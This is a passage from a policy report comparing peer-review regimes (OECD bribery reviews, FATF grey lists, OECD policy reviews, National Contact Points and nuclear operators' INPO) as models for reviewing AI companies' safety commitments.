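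The group was more demanding with other countries at the same meeting. It asked Germany, Mexico, Peru and Slovenia for written reports, but the record does not specify a written report from the United States. It was also writing to ministers in Norway and Spain, inviting Denmark's ambassador, and following up on missions to Slovenia and Peru. The mission to Peru had dealt partly with the independence of prosecutors. At that meeting, the group did not write to a US minister, summon the US ambassador, demand an action plan or call for a mission, and it issued no public statement or due diligence warning about the United States. The invitation to report back was at most a spoken version of expedited reporting, the mildest measure on the group's list.

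The group had some reason for restraint. The pause was only a month old and officially temporary, whereas the other countries had neglected recommendations for years. But the group ordered a repeat review of Britain three months after prosecutors there dropped a single investigation, into BAE Systems. The comparison is inexact because Britain had also failed to pass a new bribery law, though the American order affected every new case.

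In June, according to press reports that Miller & Chevalier cite, the Justice Department did send a delegation, led by Matthew Galeotti, the head of its criminal division. The agenda included an "ad hoc oral report" by the United States. Blanche had issued the new guidelines only days earlier, so Galeotti could tell the other members that enforcement had resumed. The prospect of facing them may have encouraged the department to finish the guidelines early, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the order required new guidelines anyway. Miller & Chevalier thought it unclear whether the briefing had eased the members' concerns. American enforcement was still slow a year later.

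Some members also acted outside the group. Moody reports in *The European Response to DOJ's FCPA Enforcement Pause* that Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint taskforce of anti-corruption prosecutors on 20 March 2025. Just Security describes the taskforce as an attempt to make up for the American absence. In May 2026, Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021, under which the defence company Ultra Electronics must pay £10 million in fines over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria. It is not clear that the taskforce contributed to the agreement.

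Other countries can replace only part of what American prosecutors did, because large bribery cases often depend on evidence from several countries. IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* cites a Milan lawyer who said that extradition requests from the United States had declined significantly during the pause. The Justice Department also proposed closing eight of its liaison posts abroad, including those in Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

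### A wider decline

Enforcement was weakening well before 2025. Transparency International's count of active enforcers fell from seven to four between 2018 and 2020, while the group was carrying out its strictest phase of reviews and praising the United States. In January 2026, the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026) still described "significant gaps" in enforcement and uneven progress across countries.

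Other members were poorly placed to criticize the United States. Even after the cuts, it resolved two corporate cases and won two trials against individuals in 2025, although a judge later overturned one of the convictions. Sixteen parties had never reported a sanction, so their officials could hardly offer their own governments' enforcement as an example. Those parties' inaction also supported the administration's argument that American companies faced unfair competition.

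### A public record, but little cost

The reviews did give outsiders a baseline for measuring the later decline, because the group had counted American cases in 2020 and 2022 using figures that the United States supplied or accepted. The record of March 2025 also shows that other parties objected within weeks. A future administration or Congress could cite the figures and the objections to argue for restoring enforcement, much as British reformers could use the group's earlier reports once a scandal had occurred.

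But the reviewers did not have to discover anything, because Trump had announced the pause publicly. Since detection was certain, the credibility of the commitment depended on the consequences of breaking it, which for the United States were some uncomfortable meetings. Similarly, if a leading AI company openly dropped a safety commitment, its peers could record the change but could not add much to what the company had already admitted.

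The group's most costly measure, a due diligence warning, would probably have worked less well against the United States than against Türkiye, because many of the banks and trading partners that would have to act on it need access to American markets and dollars. The American government can also impose large costs on other members. In July 2026, it announced a 25% tariff on imports from Brazil, another party to the Convention. One of its stated reasons was that Brazil did too little to enforce its laws against bribery and corruption.

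## The Financial Action Task Force: non-binding standards and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets non-binding standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It publishes the names of countries that fall short and updates its lists every February, June and October, whereas the Working Group on Bribery monitors a binding treaty and seldom warns the public about one of its members. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* counts 205 countries and territories that have committed "at the highest political level" to the standards, more than four times as many as have joined the Anti-Bribery Convention. The FATF standards are the leading case of soft law that almost every country has adopted, which makes them an obvious precedent for voluntary AI commitments.

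According to the political scientists Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), the FATF began in 1989 with a one-year mandate to find ways of fighting drug profits. Its members at first relied on peer review and explicitly rejected blacklists. They adopted blacklists in 2000 and then kept revising them, which suggests that members were disappointed with the early versions. The present system dates from 2010.

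### Two sets of grades

The standards are called the 40 Recommendations. In them, the FATF asks governments, among other things, to make banks check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and to ensure that investigators can find out who really owns a company. In 2022 the FATF had 37 countries and territories and two regional organisations as members. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, which apply the same standards.

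The FATF calls its peer reviews mutual evaluations. Assessors work from a handbook of almost 200 pages. They first examine the country's laws, then visit to see how the system works in practice. The country can discuss the draft report with them before the full membership debates and adopts it. The International Monetary Fund or the World Bank carries out some evaluations, so not all of them are peer reviews in the strict sense.

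The report grades the country on each of the 40 Recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. These grades measure technical compliance. It also grades effectiveness, from high to low, on 11 outcomes:

- understanding the risks and coordinating policy
- cooperating with other countries
- supervising banks and other businesses
- prevention by those businesses themselves
- keeping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts
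- using financial intelligence
- prosecuting money laundering
- confiscating the proceeds of crime
- prosecuting the financing of terrorism
- cutting off terrorists' funds
- cutting off funds for weapons of mass destruction

A government has to show inspections, prosecutions and seized assets to earn good grades for effectiveness. Reviewers could likewise grade an AI company's safety framework and its conduct separately.

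After the evaluation, the country submits follow-up reports and can improve its technical grades. In the current round, each country also receives a roadmap of key actions to complete within three years (FATF, 2026).

### Monaco's 28 months on the grey list

The FATF keeps two lists. The black list names the countries with the most serious failings, which in October 2026 were still Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", names countries that have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates.

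A country with a poor evaluation has time to fix the problems before the FATF puts it on the grey list. According to the dates in FATF (2026), the four countries added in February and June 2026 each had between 17 and 20 months after the adoption of their evaluations. If too much remains undone, the government makes a "high-level political commitment" to an action plan, and the FATF announces the listing.

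Monaco reached this point in June 2024. Its action plan was mostly about results. Monaco had to ask other countries more often to help find and seize criminal assets, impose stiffer penalties on firms that broke the rules, and finish staffing the unit that analyses suspicious transactions. It also needed more prosecutors and investigating judges, and had to seize more suspected criminal assets.

In June 2026 the FATF decided that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, explained that this decision was preliminary. Assessors still had to visit to check that the reforms had begun to work and that the government remained committed to them. The FATF removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October 2026, as Brodie (2026) reported in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*.

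Monaco, a small, rich state with a large banking business, had unusually good reasons to act quickly. Other listed countries have moved far more slowly. The June 2026 list had 22 entries, after the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia. Four of the 22 (Cameroon, Haiti, South Sudan and Vietnam) had missed every deadline in their plans. Vietnam's last deadline had passed in May 2025, and the FATF responded by "strongly" urging it to act. In October it put Vietnam on notice, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

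Syria and Yemen show a different weakness. Both made their commitments in 2010 and completed their plans by 2014, but assessors have not been able to visit safely, so both are still listed twelve years later. A bank that reads only the list cannot tell them from countries that have done very little.

### Better laws, modest results

The share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations by the FATF's standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. FATF (2022) credits its own evaluations and follow-up for the rise. Almost every country takes part, so there is no good comparison group to test this, but the improvement is large, and the reviewers had told countries which laws to change.

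The results were far worse. Of the 120 countries the FATF had evaluated by then, 97% had only low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering, and just 10% supervised those businesses effectively. The most direct comparison between laws and results is on company ownership, where 52% of countries had adequate laws but only 9% were substantially effective at keeping criminals from hiding behind shell companies. The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

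Part of this gap comes from how the FATF counts. It updated the technical grades whenever a follow-up report justified it, but took the effectiveness grades from the original evaluations, some of which were about seven years old. A country that had since started using its new laws effectively would still count as ineffective. Investigators and courts also need time to handle cases under a new law. Still, the effectiveness figures are so low that delay probably does not explain the whole gap.

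The newer ratings are not yet enough to settle the question. The first two FATF reports of the current round came out in December 2025. The FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and on Canada and Türkiye in June. Seven countries are too few to update the worldwide figures, and the new technical grades are not strictly comparable with the old ones because the standards have been revised.

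A peer review that pressed AI companies to publish better safety frameworks would probably succeed, but the FATF's experience gives much less reason to expect their conduct to improve at the same rate.

### Do banks punish listed countries?

The OECD's reviews of economic policy do not lead to a list or penalty, so the FATF's lists may explain its greater reach. Officially, the grey list is not a penalty either. The FATF does not ask banks to run extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers. It asks only that governments consider the list when they assess risks.

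National law can turn a non-binding list into an obligation. British rules require banks and other regulated firms to make extra checks on customers in any country on the FATF's current black list. Before 30 June 2026 the requirement applied to "high risk third countries", but HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that it now covers only the black list. A grey listing alone no longer triggers these checks, but it can still matter because firms must make them wherever they judge the risk to be high.

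In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse argues that markets punish listed countries. Banks use the list to judge risk and move money elsewhere, and the government reforms to get it back. In Morse's account, this works only if the organisation that publishes the list is a credible judge and the countries are competing for capital. Morse finds that the lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism.

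Morse tested the market part of the argument with quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of international bank lending. The model compared each country's liabilities before and after listing, while allowing for inflation, growth, debt and other influences. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14%, which is larger than the median fall of about 10% during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

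Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and found that it included only ten of the 47 listed countries, because the model dropped any quarter for which a country's economic statistics were incomplete. They then tried several ways of restoring the other countries. The table converts their estimates into percentages; "not significant" means the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

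| Analysis | Observations | Estimated effect of listing on bank liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 656 | Fall of about 14% |
| Same observations, without the economic controls | 656 | Fall of about 14% |
| More countries, without the controls | 2,680 | Fall of under 3%, not significant |
| More countries, with the gaps in the controls filled by estimates | 2,500 | Rise of about 5%, not significant |
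| Newer method, listings from 2010 to 2020 | Quarterly data from 2000 | Fall of about 9%, not significant |

Countries join the list at different times, and the usual method uses those already on it as a baseline for those that join later, which can distort the result. The newer method avoids this by estimating the effect separately for each group of countries listed at the same time, and comparing each group with countries that the FATF never listed. With this method, Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no significant effect on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

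This seriously weakens Morse's estimate, but it does not show that listing is harmless. The last estimate in the table has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so it is compatible with Morse's 14% fall. Using yearly data, Case-Ruchala and Nance estimated a rise of about 14%. The third analysis is much more precise and excludes a fall as large as Morse's, but it has no economic controls and relies on the method they criticize. They concede that the groups of countries are small, and claim only that a systematic financial effect is hard to justify.

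Such totals could also miss real harm, such as higher fees or payments that take a week longer. The data may also omit the countries that listing would have hurt most, because they may have reformed in time to avoid it.

Interviews as well as statistics support the case against market punishment. Case-Ruchala and Nance conducted seven interviews with people who work on the checks banks carry out, and found that banks have many sources of information besides the FATF's lists. They quote a compliance officer from earlier research who described 35 pages of lists, with twelve to a page. Large banks also buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist companies, and knowing that a customer lives in a grey-listed country is much less precise. A group of thirteen global banks has a standard questionnaire for checking other banks, with 107 questions, none about the FATF's lists.

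Some of the interviewees worked for companies that sell the more detailed information, so they had a commercial reason to think poorly of country lists. But field experiments by Findley, Nielson and Sharman point the same way. Posing as customers, the researchers sent banks suspicious requests for services, and mentioning the FATF's rules made no significant difference to how the banks replied.

### What fear can do without punishment

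Both sides of this dispute accept that the lists change what governments do. One official said the prospect of a listing concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". Industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines pushed for reform because they feared the lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance therefore call the feared harm a "rational myth", a sociological term for a procedure that looks so technical and sensible that people assume it works and rarely check.

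If they are right, the calculation behind a credible commitment needs a small correction. It should use the harm a government expects, because imagined harm deters as well as real harm for as long as the government believes in it. The myth might also help explain the FATF's uneven results, since a government that fears being listed will do what it takes to stay off the list but may have little reason to do more.

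Governments seem to have kept this belief partly because it is hard to test. A country may be listed only once in a decade, and investment rises and falls for many reasons, so a finance minister can't easily tell whether the list made a difference. Ministers who wanted the reforms anyway have no reason to dispel the fear, and neither do the consultants who help countries prepare for evaluations.

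An AI company would find out much sooner, because it and its rivals can follow its sales, large contracts and investors' willingness to pay almost continuously. If a peer review gave a leading company a very bad grade and the company signed its biggest contract the following month, companies would probably stop fearing bad grades within the quarter. One such case would be enough, because there are few frontier companies and they watch each other closely.

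Well-informed customers might impose the punishment instead. Banks could ignore the FATF's lists because they had better information from elsewhere. An AI company's customers can compare prices and test a model's abilities themselves, but they have few ways to check whether the company ran its safety tests properly. A competent review might be their best source of that information, which would satisfy Morse's first condition better than the FATF does.

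Customers and investors would also have to care about the risk that a warning describes. A customer that uses a model to write software may suffer if the model leaks its data, and would probably act on a warning about that. It has much less reason to switch suppliers if the developer did not properly test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, since the harm would fall on the public. An investor might worry more, because a disaster could destroy the developer, but may still accept a small risk of ruin for very large profits.

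So a review of AI companies probably could not rely on fear alone for long. A poor review would need to have real consequences from early on, and the British rules offer one model. A government could penalize poorly reviewed companies in its purchasing rules, or an insurer could charge them more for cover.

### Who ends up on the list

None of the 22 countries and territories on the June 2026 list is a full member of the FATF. Most are poor, at war or politically weak, though a few, such as Kuwait and Monaco, are rich, and Bulgaria belongs to the European Union. Critics conclude that the large financial powers write standards whose consequences fall on other countries.

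The FATF's figures partly justify listing more poorer countries than richer ones. More than 80% of FATF members were substantially or highly effective at understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of the countries that belong only to a regional body. Poorer countries have fewer trained investigators, and their controls are often weaker. If the list is meant to show where controls are weak, it should include more of these countries.

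But money launderers also need large financial centres, and rich countries' record is not reassuring. In the experiments with suspicious requests, banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst offenders. In August 2026 the United States stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Two months earlier, 12 of the 22 listed countries and territories were still under FATF instructions to improve their information on who owns companies or to enforce their rules about it. The FATF may yet decide that the United States meets the standard another way, and its next evaluation of the country will be a good test of whether it judges members as strictly as non-members.

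Russia is another example of the limits. The FATF has suspended Russia's membership, but the country was not on the grey list in June 2026 or on the black list in October 2026.

A list of AI companies could have the same bias. The largest developers would have the most influence over the standards and the most staff to document their compliance. A small developer with careful engineers but poor paperwork might well be listed before a market leader that tested its models too hastily, although the market leader's mistake would probably matter more.

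## OECD economic and environmental reviews: advice without penalties

The OECD also reviews its members' economic and environmental policies. No treaty obliges governments to follow the advice in these reviews, and the OECD has no equivalent of the FATF's grey list for those that ignore it. A peer review of AI companies would probably start the same way, since few companies would volunteer for penalties.

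### Who shapes the text

The Economic Surveys date from 1961 and cover most of a country's economic policy, from taxes to housing and schools. The Environmental Performance Reviews began in 1992. Environment ministers had asked for them a year earlier because, according to the OECD's *A brief history*, governments needed a way to ensure they were keeping their environmental promises.

The comparison below draws mainly on *Harder governance built on soft foundations* (2020) by Markku Lehtonen, who was a national delegate to the committee behind the environmental reviews from 1996 to 2005 and interviewed 40 people involved in the two programmes.

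| | Economic Surveys | Environmental Performance Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Time between reviews | About two years | Eight or nine years |
| Who visits the country | OECD staff | OECD staff and experts from two other countries |
| Main standard | Mainstream economics and the previous recommendations | The country's own objectives |
| Committee meeting | Half a day of fairly free discussion | A full day that largely follows a script |
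| Follow-up | A section in the next Survey | A voluntary progress report after four or five years, then the next review |

OECD staff draft each Economic Survey, and two members other than the reviewed country lead the examination in committee. The staff then revise the draft in consultation with the reviewed country, and all committee members must agree on the final version. The OECD maintains that the result does not simply accommodate the reviewed country's views. But that country sits on the committee, so it can presumably withhold agreement until the text is changed. The bribery group's rule of consensus minus one prevents this. The reviewed country's officials also discuss the conclusions at length with OECD staff during drafting.

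This influence can also sharpen the text. Officials sometimes ask for strong recommendations on a particular subject because the OECD's backing helps them win arguments at home.

A country has less say over the wording of its environmental review. It can suggest minor changes, but Lehtonen writes that the committee can to some extent impose recommendations that the country does not fully accept. OECD's brochure *Environmental Performance Reviews* (2022), however, describes approval as by consensus. The country has more influence earlier, when it chooses the subject of the in-depth chapter in consultation with OECD staff. Reviewers also judge the country mainly by its own objectives, so they may criticise an expensive way of meeting a target but tend not to question the target.

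Powerful countries also get gentler treatment. Lehtonen reports that reviewers are often more direct with small countries than with large ones, and that the environmental programme, which has less secure funding than the Economic Surveys, has to keep the biggest contributors to the OECD's budget happy. An AI review that depended on money from the largest developers would have the same problem.

### How often governments take the advice

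Edwards and a team of students at Seton Hall University tried to measure whether the Economic Surveys make a difference. They randomly selected 24 of the OECD's 34 members at the time and took the two most recent Surveys for each. These contained 1,680 recommendations, ranging from 35 for Türkiye to 117 for Japan. Two students coded each country independently and then discussed their disagreements.

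A recommendation counted as adopted if it led to, or at least preceded, any official change in the same spirit, even a partial one. Governments had adopted 52% of the recommendations by this measure, and another 28% were pending. Adoption ranged from 25% in Slovakia to 75% in Portugal.

This definition of adoption is generous. One recommendation urged France to make it easier to enter professions such as architecture, veterinary medicine and hairdressing. If France had relaxed the rules only for hairdressers, the recommendation would presumably have counted as adopted. The advice covered budgets, social policy, finance and competition, but Edwards gives adoption rates only by country, so readers cannot tell whether governments took the hard advice or the easy advice.

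Edwards accepts that nobody can know how many reforms would have happened anyway, and so looks at countries in economic crisis, where reform should be politically hardest. These countries adopted 60% of the recommendations, compared with 51% elsewhere. Greece's adoption rate rose from 46% before its crisis to 62% during it, and Hungary's rose from 59% to 73%. Edwards concludes that the reviews can lead to reform.

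The comparison is seriously flawed because Edwards classified a country as in crisis if it had a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF pays out its loans in instalments and can stop paying if the borrower does not carry out agreed reforms, which often resemble the OECD's advice, for example on cutting deficits. The IMF's loan conditions may therefore explain the extra reforms, in which case the figures are better evidence for penalties than for advice. Even so, two of the six crisis countries, Iceland at 43% and Ireland at 51%, did no better than the average country outside a crisis.

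In the OECD's *In-depth Evaluation of the Economic and Development Review Committee* (2021), members rated the Surveys' impact on their own policies as "high to very high". But the evaluators found it generally difficult to separate the Surveys' contribution from other influences on policy. They also noted that some recommendations recur from one Survey to the next. Repetition can keep attention on a difficult reform, as they point out, but it also means that a government can keep turning down the same advice.

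### Learning and judging

People who want stronger reviews usually ask for common criteria, blunter language and less influence for the reviewed country. Lehtonen calls such changes "hardening" and argues that they can do harm. In Lehtonen's account, the reviews work mainly through officials who get to know and trust each other, and the threat of penalties would make these officials less frank, as Comley also thinks. In *OECD and harder governance* (2021), a summary for Pompeu Fabra University (UPF), Lehtonen warns that more shaming could lead governments to send delegates with strict instructions, turning a frank discussion into a confrontational negotiation.

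Some of this tension already exists in the environmental reviews. Delegates from countries with advanced environmental policies, such as Canada, Finland and the Netherlands, wanted "punchy" recommendations that the press and politicians would notice. Southern European delegates replied that direct language could cause offence. When a minister leads the reviewed country's delegation, the review gets more attention, but other delegates may hesitate to ask critical questions. Members had hoped the second round of reviews would make countries easier to compare, but OECD staff held back, fearing a backlash from countries that disliked strict comparisons.

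Lehtonen's argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is old, and the study does not measure whether softer reviews change policy more than harder ones do. The bribery group also gives some reason for doubt. Most of the participants Jongen surveyed relied on its much harsher procedure to learn what other countries were doing, so pressure evidently does not rule out learning. But Lehtonen is mostly worried about getting officials to admit their own mistakes, which is harder than finding out about other countries' laws. AI companies would have an extra reason to stay silent, because an engineer's admission that the company botched a safety test could help a future plaintiff.

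The opposing view is that governments ignore reviews that have no consequences. *Global Oversight*, a chapter of the IMF's own history, supports this view. In the 1990s, countries that did not need to borrow and did not mind disapproval "could freely ignore the Fund's counsel, and often did". IMF staff write this advice, so it is not peer review, but governments have much the same incentive to ignore it. The history also attributes some failures to weak, unclear or short-sighted advice.

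The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lehtonen accepts that earlier research found little direct effect of OECD reviews on national policy, though peer pressure worked best on countries that lagged behind the others. The two sides mainly disagree about whether slow, indirect effects are worth protecting even if that means less accountability. Such effects may well be worth protecting for a government that wants better policy in ten years, but they are much less useful to outsiders who need to know whether an AI company ran the tests it promised for a model it is releasing next week.

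### The offices that hear complaints about companies

Another set of OECD reviews, which covers offices called National Contact Points, was voluntary at first but later became compulsory. Each of the 52 governments that have signed up to the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations on responsible business conduct, must run one of these offices. Anyone can complain to the office about a company, including an AI company, and it can offer mediation and publish its conclusions. In May 2025, for example, the Dutch office found that Uber had failed to follow the guidelines on drivers' earnings, on blocking drivers from the app and on consulting them.

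These offices are supposed to be equally effective, but according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), their staffing ranges from a tenth of a full-time post to seven posts. From 2009 to 2024, the offices could volunteer for review by their peers.

Three civil society groups examined the results in Accountability Counsel, ICAR and OECD Watch's *Advancing and Strengthening the OECD National Contact Point Peer Review Process* (2018). They interviewed 27 people, including reviewers, staff of reviewed offices, and representatives of business, labour and campaign groups. Most thought the reviews worthwhile, and staff at one office saw theirs as a chance to push for more government support. But the groups found serious faults:

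- The reviewed office collected the questionnaires that outsiders filled in about it, and could sit in on their meetings with the reviewers. Some feared reprisals or a damaged working relationship.
- Later review teams typically made six recommendations, however many problems an office had.
- Reviewers did not compare offices, so good ones got little credit and weak ones were harder to spot.
- Offices had to report back after a year but did not have to publish the report.

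The recommendations were also weakly worded. Reviewers advised the Belgian office "to consider the possible inclusion" of campaign groups among its members. The office considered the idea and decided to start with an annual meeting with them instead. Belgium also declined to give the office a dedicated budget, although the office said that money and staff were still a problem. Reviewers wanted Denmark to remove a five-year limit on complaints, but Denmark kept it, saying that the limit was in Danish law. The groups thought it unlikely that either country would face consequences.

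These groups campaign for tougher treatment of companies, so they had reason to want stronger offices. But they based many of their criticisms on the wording of the reviews and on the offices' own follow-up reports, which anyone could check.

### Compulsory reviews since 2025

In 2017, governments set a goal of having every office reviewed by 2023, and they later allowed an extra year because of the pandemic. According to OECD's *2024 National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* (2025), seven of the 52 offices still had not been reviewed when the voluntary system ended: those of Colombia, Egypt, Greece, Jordan, Mexico, Tunisia and Ukraine. Reviewing the other 45 is a good result for a voluntary system, but it fell short of the goal.

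The 2023 update of the guidelines made periodic reviews compulsory, and the first eight began in 2025. At that rate, a full round will take six or seven years. The first eight include Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, which the civil society groups had studied. The Dutch review, led by Denmark and Lithuania, is complete. Its recommendations are firmer than many earlier recommendations and include set timelines for mediation, according to OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective but heavy caseloads are putting it* (2026).

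Campaigners remain sceptical. In *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, Ingrams observes that most of the new good practices for the offices are still only recommendations, and expects their effectiveness to depend on political will. OECD Watch, which represents civil society at the OECD, wrote after nine years of taking part that many of its members had lost confidence in the reviews. In *Implementation of recommendations to strengthen upcoming peer review processes*, it complains of serious gaps in the process and the template that reviewers use.

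### What advice alone can deliver

The complaint offices give a better idea than Edwards's figures do of which advice gets results. In 2018, the civil society groups found that offices had concentrated on easy improvements, such as publicising the guidelines at conferences. The OECD's more recent figures show reasonable progress a year or so after a review:

| Year of report back | Recommendations | Fully implemented | Partly | Not at all |
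|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 71 | 37% | 58% | 6% |
| 2025 | 68 | 53% | 37% | 10% |

Different offices reported each year, so the table does not show a trend. The figures also seem to rely largely on the offices' own accounts. Offices set up advisory boards and improved their websites, but struggled with recommendations for more money, more staff or a new structure. Those decisions usually belong to someone more senior, who has to take the money from something else. In 2025, 38% of the offices still had no more than one full-time post, while complaints reached 120, more than twice the previous high.

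A purely advisory review of AI companies would probably have similar results. Within a year, a company might document its tests better and publish a contact for reporting problems, but it would be much less likely to give its safety team more computing power or delay a profitable release, unless its executives already wanted to.

The reviewers would also have less authority than the OECD's economists. Lehtonen attributes some of the Economic Surveys' strength to beliefs about good policy shared by economists at the OECD and in national ministries. Energy reviews lack this advantage because experts disagree about matters such as nuclear power. AI developers also disagree about how large the risks are and which tests can detect them, so a company could more easily dismiss a critical review as one side's opinion.

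Even so, regular reviews can reliably produce a public record of what reviewers advised and what the reviewed party did about it. The environmental reviews do this poorly, because they are so far apart that many of the officials responsible have moved on by the next one. Reviews of AI companies would have to be far more frequent than even the Economic Surveys, because the companies release new models so often.

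## Nuclear plant operators reviewing each other after Three Mile Island

The reviews described so far are between governments. The main case of peer review among companies is in American nuclear power, where operators review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO keeps its reviews much more secret than the OECD does, but a bad result can have worse consequences for the company reviewed.

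### Why the operators founded INPO

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The plant contained the damage, but public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

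*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which drew on well over a hundred interviews, described the industry's safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling. Officials recalled that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The book's title refers to what operators learned from the accident. Voters and politicians did not distinguish carefully between good operators and bad ones, so the worst-run plant in the country could ruin all the others. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, was still saying "we sink or swim together" three decades later in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

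This shared reputation gave well-run companies a selfish reason to inspect badly run ones, and to pay for the inspections. Governments have a weaker motive to review each other's enforcement of foreign bribery laws, because when one country fails to prosecute, its neighbours may lose some contracts but their export industries won't close down.

### From the visit to the grade

After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years.

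An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are staff from other companies who join for that one visit. The team spends two weeks analysing data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings and going over them with INPO's president. It watches operators deal with simulated emergencies and looks at maintenance, training and the way managers respond to problems. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim at ticking boxes. After the review, the plant must set out what it will do about each problem, and INPO checks more often on plants that perform badly.

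INPO can hire people who know as much as those they inspect, because it matches the industry's salaries. The companies it inspects fund it according to how many reactors they own, and its 2010 budget was $99 million. Their chief executives make up most of INPO's board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the inspected companies pay them, and has criticized some inspections as too lenient.

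INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president reads out every site's grade to the chief executives in a private room. About 40% of sites get a 1, slightly more get a 2, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A former senior manager compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award. At the dinner after the meeting, INPO congratulates the plants that earned a 1 and does not mention the others.

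The meeting puts pressure on chief executives, who can replace a plant manager or approve a repair the next morning. This avoids a problem that weakened the OECD's bribery reviews, which put pressure on officials who could not change their government's policy. Attendance is compulsory. Morris told Claims Journal that he always knew more about the state of his company's two nuclear units than about some of its coal-fired ones.

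The public learns almost nothing from these reviews. INPO shares useful lessons on a private website, but removes the name of the plant. Supporters think this secrecy makes staff more candid, much as Comley and Lehtonen argue about government officials. It also prevents people who live near a plant from looking up its grade.

### The insurer and the regulator

One of the two outside bodies that see the results is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. It covers damage to the plants and some of the cost of lost power, and according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), it provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear plants. NEIL's staff can read the grades at INPO's office, and plants with good grades pay lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would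 arrange equally good oversight. No company had left when the oil spill commission reported in 2011, and the commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects plants and can shut them down. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also stations inspectors at the plants, who are supposed to read INPO's report when their plant receives it.

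This arrangement was less reliable than it appeared. In December 1993, the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's findings at 56 plants with the NRC's own assessments and reported many disparities. NRC (1994), a reply to a senator about one of the plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, argued that the two bodies agreed on the plant's overall safety, and that INPO's findings from a two-week visit would naturally be more detailed than a summary of up to two years of inspections. This was a fair answer, since the findings the NRC had missed were fairly minor. But the agency also discovered that a supervisor had never read the INPO report, although the agency's rules required it, and that similar lapses had occurred at other plants.

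The NRC's policy was not to follow up on INPO's findings unless they raised a significant safety issue. This protects candour but leaves the remaining findings to the companies. Some critics thought the NRC deferred too much to the industry in general. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999) takes its title from a 1987 complaint by an NRC official.

### Peach Bottom: when private pressure failed

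In the mid-1980s, Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO's private criticism of its Peach Bottom plant for more than three years. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the dispute in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's directors. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf, which gave outsiders an unusually full record of how INPO operated.

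In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the company's two top executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that many of the problems were old. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. The executives were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a small team back in April 1986 and met both men privately. The NRC's chairman also met the chief executive in November 1986. By then INPO had evaluated the plant again and raised its grade to 4.

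On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but Pate's letter gives a different account. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric in late 1986 to make its operators more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. Pate's account is probably right, because he had an incentive to credit INPO and didn't.

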